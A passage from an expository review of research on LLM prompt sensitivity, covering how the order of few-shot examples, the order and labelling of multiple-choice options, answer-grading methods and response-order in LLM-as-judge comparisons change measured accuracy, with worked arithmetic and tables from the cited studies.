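The experiments tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, using 8 to 28 examples per prompt and 500 test questions. Sensitivity to the order of the examples averaged 1.97 points, and sensitivity to which examples were chosen averaged 2.25. The two were closest on classification tasks. On mathematics problems, where the model writes out an answer, the choice of examples mattered more than their order (2.2 points against 1.4 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems). For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than choice (2.3 against 2.0).

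If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. The swings were much larger in 2021, when the standard deviation on SST-2 was often around 10 points. Scores still vary a great deal for some combinations of model and test. On DBPedia, the test with 14 topics, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% over 128 orders, but 63.7% with orders that Li and colleagues selected using separate labelled questions.

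The near-equality of the two averages is less informative than it seems. We can split each score in the grid into four parts:

accuracy = overall average + effect of the set + effect of the order + effect of the combination

The last part, which covers cases where an order suits one set and not another, adds equally to both measures, and so does chance. If two prompts differ on a tenth of the 500 answers, with gains and losses equally likely, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1 point. The two measures would therefore be close even if no order were better than any other in general. The data do support the more modest conclusion that reordering a given set can change accuracy about as much as replacing it.

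Li and colleagues' test of transfer fits this reading. When they used the best order for GSM8K on MATH, a set of competition problems, nine models averaged 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for the best order for MATH. There was little reason to expect the order to transfer, because an "order" here is a rearrangement of an alphabetical list, and the two lists contain different problems.

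Order can also matter little. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that, in its text-classification and regression tasks, the standard deviation of the loss (a measure of prediction error) across orders was only about 11% of the average loss.

### From ten examples to a thousand

In the 2021 experiments, adding examples did not reliably reduce the effect of order, but the prompts were short. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested models that accept much longer prompts, with up to about 2,000 examples. They shuffled the examples and counted how many answers changed. On every classification test, shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10.

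Part of the reason may be that the models were also much more accurate with 1,000 examples, and so perhaps less often close to a tie between two labels. Random shuffles of a long list also resemble one another, because each one scatters every label throughout the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues also tried placing all the examples of each label together. On a test with 151 kinds of customer request, this lowered one model's accuracy by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples, but made hardly any difference with few examples. A long prompt therefore protects against an unlucky shuffle, but a user who pastes in a spreadsheet sorted by label could still lose a lot of accuracy.

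The reassuring result may not extend to examples that include written-out reasoning. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, shuffled such examples five times and report that accuracy varies more as the number of examples increases. When they repeated the experiment with new examples, the results were mixed. From 16 to 128 examples, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B on number theory, but fell from 0.9 to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B.

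They also compared two deliberately constructed orders of the same geometry problems, one that moved gradually from each problem to the next and one that changed direction abruptly. With 16 examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the gradual order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. With 128 examples, it scored 75.1% and 74.5%. Order can therefore still affect a strong recent model's accuracy, but this comparison does not support the idea that the effect grows with the number of examples.

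### Prompts without worked examples

Most people who use a chat model ask their question without giving examples, and even software developers seldom include them. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) labelled the techniques in about 57,500 prompts from public code. Sample outputs made up 3.34% of all the techniques they found, while assigning the model a role made up over 45%. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) analysed 2,163 prompt templates from applications, and examples were not among the four most common components.

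Strong models may also have little to gain from examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples with worked reasoning did not improve recent strong models at mathematics and mainly showed them how to lay out the answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that such examples, taken from the test's own dataset, significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. However, Chung and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 66.2% to 73.1% by increasing the number of examples from 16 to 128. The order of examples therefore matters today mainly in tests of base models and in the minority of applications that include examples.

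Even without worked examples, the order of other lists in a prompt can affect accuracy. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 recent models 2,000 short texts with no worked examples and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. The true split was always 55% to 45%. They arranged the same texts in seven patterns, and every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst patterns. These gaps are rough estimates, because each pattern had only about 30 trials per model and the best and worst were picked afterwards. But models were generally most accurate when the texts with the majority label came first.

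This is the reverse of the recency bias in GPT-3, and the cause is probably different. Chen and colleagues read 222 pieces of written reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mostly went through texts from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. A model that stops there will get the answer wrong whenever the first 900 texts all belong to the minority.

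## Experiments on the order of the answer options

Reordering the options of a question sometimes changed GPT-4's answer. On one CommonsenseQA question, it switched from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window" when three of the five options traded places. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, give this example. They tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. For each set, they measured accuracy with the options in their usual order, and then the lowest and highest accuracy that reordering could produce (all in per cent):

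| Questions (number of options) | GPT-4, usual order | GPT-4, lowest to highest | InstructGPT, usual order | InstructGPT, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 84.3 | 71.7–94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3–91.4 |
| Logical deduction (3) | 92.3 | 84.2–97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6–98.7 |
| Abstract algebra (4) | 57.0 | 27.0–80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0–72.0 |
| High-school chemistry (4) | 71.9 | 48.3–90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3–82.8 |
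| Professional law (4) | 66.1 | 53.4–78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7–74.3 |

The narrowest gap is 13 points and the widest 74, which the abstract gives as 75.

The gaps are this large because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka picked the best and worst order separately for each question, knowing the right answer. A question counts towards the highest score if the model gets it right in at least one order, and towards the lowest score only if the model gets it right in every order. The gap is therefore the share of questions the model gets right in some orders but not others.

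Reordering a whole test once changes a model's score much less than switching from the best to the worst order for each question. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right in every order, 20 wrong in every order, and the other 20 right in half of the orders. It scores 80 with the best order for each question and 60 with the worst. But in a single random shuffle of the test, it will get about 10 of the 20 unstable questions right and score about 70. The scores from two such shuffles typically differ by only about 3 points, because gains on some questions largely cancel losses on others.

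Guessing also inflates the gap. A model that picked one of four letters at random in each of the 24 possible orders would almost certainly be right at least once and wrong at least once on every question, so its gap would be nearly 100 points. InstructGPT scored 33% on abstract algebra, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a 70-point gap there is unsurprising. GPT-4's 13-point gap on logical deduction is more informative, since the model normally got 92% of those questions right.

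Adding worked examples to the prompt helped only a little. With five examples, GPT-4's gap shrank from 53 points to 44 on abstract algebra and from 23 to 16 on CommonsenseQA, but stayed at 25 on professional law.

### Shuffling a whole test

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the options of every MMLU question twice and ran ten open models on the original and both shuffled versions. They used an unusual measure, which counts a question only if the model gets it right in both the original order and the shuffled order, and averages the result over the two shuffles. All ten models scored lower on this measure than on the original version, by 5 to 15 points. The measure can't exceed the original accuracy, so even a model with the same accuracy on all three versions would show a drop if it got different questions right each time.

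We can estimate how large a drop to expect from lucky guesses alone. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and the share it gets right both times is *k* + (1 − *k*)/16. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 66.4% on the original test, which gives *k* = 55.2% and predicts that it would get 58.0% right both times. The observed figure is also 58.0%. Here are five of the models, with the prediction worked out in the same way:

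| Model | Original MMLU | Right both times | Predicted from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 80.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 54.7 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 51.7 | 38.0 | 39.6 |

The prediction is within 4 points for all ten models. Most of the reported drop is therefore what we would see if the models knew some answers and their other answers varied with the order in no particular pattern. Gupta and colleagues say the measure is meant to remove answers that were right by chance. It does that well, but it is much weaker evidence for the claim in the title.

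Some models fell a few points short of the prediction, and shuffling may have made the test slightly harder for them. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of the original questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers from small to large. Shuffling destroys that order, which guides to writing exams for people recommend keeping.

Small changes in accuracy can still change a ranking. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects after rewriting by hand any option that referred to another. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth as its accuracy dropped by 8.3 points, and Llama-2-13B-chat rose from ninth to fifth.

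These shifts in rank reflect small differences in score. The three subjects have only about 300 questions between them, and after the shuffle the models in third to ninth place all scored between 33% and 40%. A model could cross that whole range by getting about 20 more questions right or wrong. The top two models kept their places. The figure in the abstract, shifts of up to eight places, covers all the changes that Alzahrani and colleagues tried, including new option symbols and other scoring methods.

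### Moving the correct answer to one letter

A random shuffle spreads the correct answers over all the letters, so a model's preference for one letter helps on some questions and hurts on others. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) exposed this preference in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by putting the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, and so on. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the ordinary MMLU, 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when they were all at D. An instruction-tuned Falcon-40B showed the opposite tendency, scoring 38.3% with A and 69.1% with D. GPT-3.5 did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%).

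Alzahrani and colleagues ran the same test on their 11 models and found the widest range for Llama-2-7B, from 66.4% at A to 23.4% at D. Yi-6B, which had fallen six places in the shuffling experiment, stayed between 58.6% and 64.4%. A model can evidently be unstable under shuffling without strongly favouring any letter.

The favoured letter differed between sizes of LLaMA, even though the models were trained on the same text. This was evidence against Zheng and colleagues' expectation that a model might favour letters that were common as answers in its training data. They suspect a complicated mixture of causes, including the model's size and the order of its training data.

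### Letter or position?

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, A is the first option and D the last. A model that keeps choosing A may therefore favour the letter "A" (a letter preference) or whichever option comes first (a position preference). Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two in 20 models.

They measured the imbalance using recall. The recall of A is the share of questions with the correct answer at A that the model gets right, and a model that favours A will have a high recall for A and lower ones for the other letters. The standard deviation of the four recalls is zero if the model does equally well wherever the correct answer stands. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. They then changed the labels in three ways:

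- They used other labels in their natural order. The standard deviation was 6.8 with a, b, c, d and 3.8 with 1, 2, 3, 4.
- They shuffled the labels, so that a list might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A pure position preference would now fall on all the letters equally, and the imbalance between letters would vanish. It hardly changed, at 5.1.
- They removed the labels and had the model write out the option it chose. The standard deviation fell to 1.0, while accuracy stayed almost the same (66.7% against 67.2%).

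The last two results are clear evidence of a letter preference in GPT-3.5. Over all 20 models, removing the labels reduced the standard deviation on MMLU by 6.4 points on average, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that letter preference is the main cause. The effect varied by model. The standard deviation fell from 17.4 to 2.6 for LLaMA-13B but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for LLaMA-30B, and it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama-2-13B. A rise could mean that a letter preference and a position preference had been partly cancelling each other.

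Removing the letters also changed the method of scoring, so the difference in bias may not be due only to the letters. Zheng and colleagues used first-token scoring for the open models when the options had letters, but without letters they had to rank the options by the probability of their full text. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the letters in the prompt but ranked the options by their text, and this too gave less bias than ranking the letters. Perhaps the preference affects answers mainly when a model has to produce a letter rather than only read one.

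Alzahrani and colleagues also repeated a version of the shuffled-label test, moving each letter with its option. The change in imbalance varied so much between models that they judged the test inconclusive. Replacing the letters with rare symbols was also inconclusive, since accuracy fell for every model and most became more biased.

#### A judges' exam with the questions hidden

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 questions from the exam for Ukraine's appellate judges to study how often a model can pick the right option without seeing the question. A model that prefers one position can appear to have this ability. Without the questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose A in 92% of trials and scored 29%, which seems better than chance, but A was the correct answer to 29% of the questions.

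To remove this problem, Ovcharov took 400 of the questions and put the correct answer in each of the four places in turn, still hiding the question. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct answer in a given place equals how often it chooses that place, so the four accuracies add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers some places. A total above 100% shows that the model is using the content.

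Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first only 8%. Its accuracy ranged from 12% when the correct answer came first to 65% when it came last. The accuracies for the four positions added up to 143%, more than the 100% expected from a model that ignores content, so it used the content despite its strong position preference. GPT-5.6 scored around 50% wherever the correct answer was placed, for a total of 201%. Amazon's Nova Pro had a moderate position preference, but its total of 109% was not clearly different from 100%.

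Ovcharov then replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones and with digits. Sonnet chose the first option 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time under the three sets of labels, so the low rate didn't depend on the symbol A. How often it chose the last option did vary, from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters. Ovcharov concludes that the bias comes more from position than from the labels.

The experiment is limited because all three sets of labels run in their natural order. A model that avoided the first label of any series, whether "A" or "1", would produce the same result as one that avoided the first position. Zheng and colleagues had also seen little change when they replaced letters with digits, and they considered this consistent with a letter preference. Only shuffling the labels can separate the two explanations, and Ovcharov didn't try that.

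Hiding the question leaves the model with little reason to choose any option, so a weak preference can decide the answer. With the question visible, Sonnet answered about three quarters of the questions correctly under all three sets of labels, but Ovcharov didn't repeat the test of moving the correct answer. We therefore don't know how much of the position preference would remain in normal use.

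The two studies also tested very different models, from 2023 and 2026, so both findings could be correct for the models tested. For many purposes, the distinction between a preference for a label and a preference for a position doesn't matter. As long as the labels run from A to D down the page, the two preferences always act together, and an experiment that reorders the options measures only their combined effect.

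### A simple model of support and preference

Zheng and colleagues wrote down a simple account of how this combined preference affects an answer. They assume that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to the product of two factors, one for how well the option's content fits the question and one for how much the model favours the letter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

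score = support for the option's content + preference for its letter

The model chooses the option with the highest score. Here "preference for its letter" includes any preference for the place where the letter stands.

For the question about the planet with the shortest day, suppose that only Jupiter and Saturn are serious candidates, and that the model has a preference of 0.5 for A and none for B. Jupiter has a support of 2.0 in both rows below. Saturn has a support of 1.7 in the first row, which gives a margin of 0.3, and 1.0 in the second, which gives a margin of 1.0.

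| | Jupiter at A, Saturn at B | Saturn at A, Jupiter at B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin 0.3 | Jupiter 2.5, Saturn 1.7: answers Jupiter | Jupiter 2.0, Saturn 2.2: answers Saturn |
| Margin 1.0 | Jupiter 2.5, Saturn 1.0: answers Jupiter | Jupiter 2.0, Saturn 1.5: answers Jupiter |

The preference is the same in both rows, but it changes the answer only when the margin is smaller than 0.5. In general, the answer changes if some order gives the runner-up an advantage larger than the margin.

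With a margin of 0.3 and no preference for A, the model would give Jupiter a probability of 57% and Saturn 43%. Placing Saturn at A changes this to 45% for Jupiter and 55% for Saturn. With a margin of 1.0, the split is 73% to 27%, and placing Saturn at A reduces it only to 62% to 38%. The preference still lowers the model's confidence in Jupiter in the second case, but a tester who looks only at the chosen answers won't see it.

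Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had proposed much the same explanation in words. They conjectured that an answer changes when a model is uncertain between its two or three leading options and also favours certain positions in the list. Their example is "Most items in retail stores are what even when they are on sale?", on which both models' answers varied between "overpriced" and "expensive". More than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4's answer changed were also unstable for InstructGPT, which suggests that something about the questions makes them unstable. For over 94% of the unstable questions, the models also answered yes when asked whether more than one option could be highly probable. This figure would be more convincing alongside the same figure for stable questions, since a model might answer yes for nearly every question.

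They conjecture that the favoured place depends on the question. The equation allows this in principle, but it is most useful if each model has the same letter preferences for all questions, because a tester could then measure them on a few questions and subtract them from the rest.

### How often answers flip, and where they land

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied these effects across many models by asking every question once for each rotation of its options. A question with four options is asked four times, first in the original order. Each time after that, the last option moves to the top and the others move down one place, so every option appears at every letter exactly once.

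One of their questions asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order, and the right answer is heat. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered A in all four rotations:

| Option at A | Letter of "heat" | Model's answer | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | A | A (heat) | – | – |
| electrical | B | A (electrical) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
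| solar | C | A (solar) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light | D | A (light) | 0.68 | 0.32 |

A test in the original order would count this answer as correct. Ok and colleagues say that the question flips, because the model does not choose the same option in every rotation. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and researchers can calculate it without knowing the right answers.

Researchers often measure bias in another way, by counting how often a model chooses each letter over a whole test. If the shares are equal, their standard deviation is zero, and it grows as the answers pile up on particular letters. Ok and colleagues proved that, under rotations like these, this standard deviation is exactly the flip rate multiplied by a second quantity, the positional skew. The proof takes four steps:

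1. If a question doesn't flip, the model chooses the same option every time. That option visits every letter once, so with *K* options the answers to this question fall equally on the letters, with a share of 1/*K* each.
2. Let *F* be the flip rate, and let *g* be the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on a given letter. The share of all answers on that letter is then *f* = (1 − *F*)/*K* + *F* × *g*.
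3. Subtracting 1/*K* from both sides gives *f* − 1/*K* = *F* × (*g* − 1/*K*). Each letter's departure from an equal share is *F* times its departure among the flipping questions alone.
4. Multiplying every departure by *F* multiplies their standard deviation by *F*. So the standard deviation of *f* equals *F* times the standard deviation of *g*, which is the positional skew.

Two invented models show why it is useful to separate the factors. Each answers ten questions in four rotations, giving 40 answers. Model X flips on two questions and picks A every time on both, as in the radiator example. Model Y flips on four questions, and its 16 answers to those questions are ten As and two each of B, C and D.

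| | Flip rate | Positional skew | Share of all answers on A, B, C, D | Standard deviation of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.2 | 0.433 | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.087 |
| Model Y | 0.4 | 0.217 | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.087 |

The letter shares alone don't distinguish the two models, although Y's answers depend on the order twice as often. This also happens with real models. Qwen2.5-72B on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had nearly the same standard deviation, although one had few flips and a strong skew and the other had many flips and a mild skew.

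The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model changes its answer when the options are reordered. It also depends on balanced rotations. If some options appear under A more often than others, even a model that picks the same option in every order can choose one letter more often than the others.

### Close calls

Ok and colleagues calculated both factors for 41 checkpoints (released versions of open models) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used first-token scoring on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question.

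The flips were concentrated on questions where the two most probable letters had similar probabilities, as the additive model predicts. For each question, Ok and colleagues measured the gap between these two probabilities in the original order and checked how well a small gap identified the questions that flipped. The median AUC was 0.85, which means that a randomly chosen question that flipped has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

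This result could be partly circular, because the gap is measured from the answer in the original order, and that answer also helps determine whether the question counts as flipping. On tests with at least three options, leaving that answer out of the definition of a flip lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.82. Difficulty might also explain the result, if hard questions have small gaps and flip for some unrelated reason. But among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, a small gap still distinguished those where it moved between wrong options from those where it kept to one (AUC 0.76). The closeness of the options therefore seems to matter in itself, though Ok and colleagues don't claim to have shown that uncertainty inside the model causes the flips.

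The positional skew matched the models' letter preferences. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preferences from 5% of the questions and compared them with where the answers that flipped landed on the other 95%. On four-option tests, the two patterns had a median cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When they scrambled the letters of the estimated preferences, the similarity was about −0.1.

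The radiator question is harder to fit to one fixed set of preferences. "Electrical" had a probability of 0.56 at A. When it moved to B, its probability was at most about 0.01, while "heat", which was at C in that order, had 0.44. If Phi-3-mini is indifferent between B, C and D, the additive model can reproduce these numbers only with a preference for A of at least 4. With a preference that strong on every question, Phi-3-mini would answer A unless its support for another option over the one at A was at least roughly 98% to 2%. It seems more likely that its preference for A was unusually strong on this question, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture would allow.

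Another finding supports the same conclusion. PriDe, a correction by Zheng and colleagues that removes a language model's average letter preference, left the flip rate almost unchanged. If the language model had the same letter preferences on every question and PriDe estimated them exactly, the flips would disappear. Ok and colleagues leave open whether the remaining flips come from preferences that vary between questions, errors in the estimate or something else that the additive model omits.

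Testing only four rotations also misses some of the instability. For the models and tests that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, an average of 47% of questions flipped, compared with 38% in the four rotations. In the additive model, this is because rotations keep the same options next to each other, so they may never give the runner-up its most favourable letter while the leading option has its least favourable one.

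### How accuracy limits the flip rate

A very accurate model can't flip often. Suppose a model answers *N* questions in *K* rotations, and let *A* be its accuracy over all *NK* answers. It then gives *NK*(1 − *A*) wrong answers. Every question that flips uses up at least one of them, because a model that chooses different options in different rotations can't be right each time. The number of flipping questions is therefore at most *NK*(1 − *A*), and dividing by *N* gives the limit on the flip rate:

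flip rate ≤ *K*(1 − *A*)

With four options, a model with 90% accuracy can flip on at most 40% of questions, and one with 98% accuracy on at most 8%. At 75% accuracy or below, the formula gives 100% or more, so it sets no limit. The flip rate must therefore fall somewhat as accuracy approaches 100%, but Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models also flipped less in the range where the formula sets no limit.

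The limit does not indicate whether the stable answers are right, because a model that chose the same wrong option in every rotation would have a flip rate of zero.

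## How much of the effect comes from the way answers are graded

Many of the figures so far, including all the flip rates from Ok and colleagues, come from first-token scoring, which can record the wrong answer when a chat model puts its answer inside a phrase. Some prompts make this error more likely. Of the 12 templates that Hua and colleagues used, one includes an instruction to begin the reply with "I have chosen option", while another ends with "Response:", which a model would naturally follow with a letter. The two templates could produce very different scores even if the model named the same option under both.

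Hua and colleagues argue that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from grading problems like this one. They tested four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they graded the open models both by the probabilities of the options and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the differences between templates.

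The largest change was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under probability scoring, its accuracy ranged across the templates from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Probability scoring had evidently worked well with the best template but missed many correct answers with others.

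The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues ranked the four open models under each template and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings for every pair of templates. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

Other results support the case that grading contributes to the effect. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the scores on ARC-Challenge. On MATH, where the usual grading software simplifies algebra and recognizes equivalent expressions, the rankings were equally stable with the software and the judge (0.96 for both), so a tester doesn't need a model judge if the software reads answers well. Older chat models behaved like newer ones. For Llama-2-7B, switching to the judge raised the average from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation from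 14 points to 1.8. This is evidence that better grading, and not only better models, accounts for the low variation in scores.

### Stable averages can hide changing answers

The results are less tidy on the other two multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column of this table comes from a check by human graders:

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, probability scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions graded the same under all 12 templates |
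|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers its correlation with the original from 1 to 0.8. An average correlation of 0.50 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, therefore means that the order of the four models still depended a good deal on the template. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 on GPQA with all seven models. But if the commercial models always score higher than the small open ones, including them raises the correlation without making the order of the small ones any more stable.

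For the human check, Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks and one model's replies under all 12 templates, and three students marked every reply right or wrong. Overall, 73% of questions received the same mark under every template, which they read as evidence that templates have minimal impact. The mark changed with the template on the other 27%, including nearly half of the GPQA questions.

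These changes are compatible with the tiny standard deviation on ARC-Challenge, because average accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change. If 14% of the 1,172 questions in the standard test set are unstable, that is about 164 questions. If each of these had an independent 50% chance of being answered correctly under each template, the number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of about 6.4, or 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, which is the figure for Gemma-2 under the judge.

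The 73% is only a rough measure of stability. It counts a question as changed even if the model gets it right under 11 templates and wrong under just one, but it misses changes from one wrong option to another. Some of the changes on the open-ended tests also have other causes. The MATH templates came with different worked examples, and on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the students often disagreed about what was right.

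Hua and colleagues show that grading caused most of the large swings in average accuracy when they reworded instructions for chat models. They didn't repeat Sclar and colleagues' separator tests or Su and colleagues' delimiter tests. Both sets of tests used worked examples, and Sclar and colleagues tested mostly base models. Hua and colleagues also kept the options in the same order in all 12 templates, changing only the wording and the labels ("A)", "[A]", "Option 1"), so their results provide little evidence about the effects of reordering.

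### Reordered options and written answers

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested answer reordering in *Look at the Text*. They gave MMLU questions to four chat models, told them to reply with a single letter, and checked whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option named in the written reply. They trained a separate model on hand-labelled examples to identify the option each reply named, and it was right more than 99% of the time.

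Despite the instruction, the two methods often gave different answers. Another test shuffled the options several times and measured the entropy of each model's answers, in bits. The entropy is 0 if the model picks the same option every time and 1 if its answers split evenly between two options.

| Model | Replies that differ from the first-token answer | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
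|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Scoring the written reply instead of the first token removed about 35% of the entropy for three of the models and none for Mistral. Mistral usually begins its reply with the letter it chose, so first-token scoring was already measuring its real answer, and that answer still depended on the order of the options. Grading therefore accounts for part of the effect of reordering in models that don't start with a letter, but a large part of the effect remains in all four models.

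Reading the probabilities at the wrong token explains only a little of the gap. Gemma often starts its response with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, so Wang and colleagues also tried reading the probabilities one or two tokens later. This made the answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones.

Written replies can also give a false impression of stability. Llama-2-7B showed no letter preference on the MMLU subject Moral Scenarios because it refused to answer any of the 895 questions. A tester who saw only the bias score would have thought the written answers were perfectly balanced. First-token scoring would have been no better, because it would have assigned a letter to each refusal.

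Switching from probability scoring to written answers can raise one model's score and lower another's. On one of the cybersecurity tests audited in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% to 85.9% with written answers, while Gemma-4 fell from 86.6% to 45.7%. Gemma-4 is unlikely to have ranked so many correct options first by luck, so its lower score probably reflects how it wrote its answers or how the software read them.

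### When the software can't read the reply

The clearest measurements of this problem are in *Format Sensitivity Index*, for which Deep Pankajbhai Mehta of Adobe collected 140,000 replies from four chat models. Mehta put the same questions into five wrappers, meaning the text around a question that specifies the reply format. The five formats were the bare answer, a JSON object with a single field, labelled lines, labelled lines between markers for the beginning and end of the answer, and reasoning followed by an answer. Software then tried to extract an answer from each reply, and a reply it couldn't read counted as wrong.

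For each model and task, Mehta took the gap between the best and worst wrapper, both in accuracy and in the share of replies that the software could read. These are the averages over seven tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with JSON. The wrapper's instructions prohibited Markdown, but 85.3% of its replies began with Markdown code-block markers. The software could read only 2.8% of its replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Qwen's replies were readable under every wrapper, and its accuracy barely changed. Qwen was also by far the largest of the four models, which may be part of the reason.

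In a regression that allowed for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, the share of readable replies accounted for 82% of the remaining variation in accuracy. A drop of 10 points in readable replies went with a drop of about 8 points in accuracy. Much of this follows from the grading rule. If a model gets 80% of its readable answers right and every unreadable reply scores zero, losing 10 points of readable replies lowers accuracy by 8 points. The regression shows how much of the loss came about in this way, but not whether the unreadable replies contained correct answers.

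The test itself probably caused some of the unreadable replies. Mehta limited every reply to 24 tokens, about the length of a sentence. One wrapper required the model to reason before stating an answer, and with so little room, a reply could be cut off before it reached the answer.

#### A broken reply and a changed answer

Suppose the correct option is C and the wrapper asks for JSON. One model puts a valid JSON object containing C inside a Markdown code block. Another writes valid JSON containing A. Strict grading software scores both zero, so a table of accuracies would show the same sensitivity to the wrapper for both models.

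Only the second model has changed its answer. A few lines of code that strip the Markdown marks would recover the first model's C, so its low score is evidence about how well it follows layout instructions. No grader could recover a C from the second model, because the wrapper affected which option it chose. Only this second kind of failure is evidence about how a model reaches an answer. Both are real failures for a company whose program needs valid JSON, but they have different remedies.

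A tester can separate grading effects from differences in the replies by grading the same replies again with more tolerant software. Any points that come back were lost in the grading. If two wrappers still score differently, the replies themselves differ. Mehta found some differences in the replies, since certain wrappers raised accuracy even where nearly all replies were already readable. But when Mehta repeated the identical prompt five times, 42% of the questions got more than one answer, so small gaps between wrappers could be chance.

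### Judges that change their verdict

A language model used as a judge can interpret replies that simple software can't parse, but it can also be sensitive to order. The best-known cases come from judges that compare two responses and pick the better one. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare the responses of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with those of two other models on 80 questions. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the responses the second time, and instructed the judge in the prompt not to let the order affect its judgment.

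| Judge | Vicuna's rival | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

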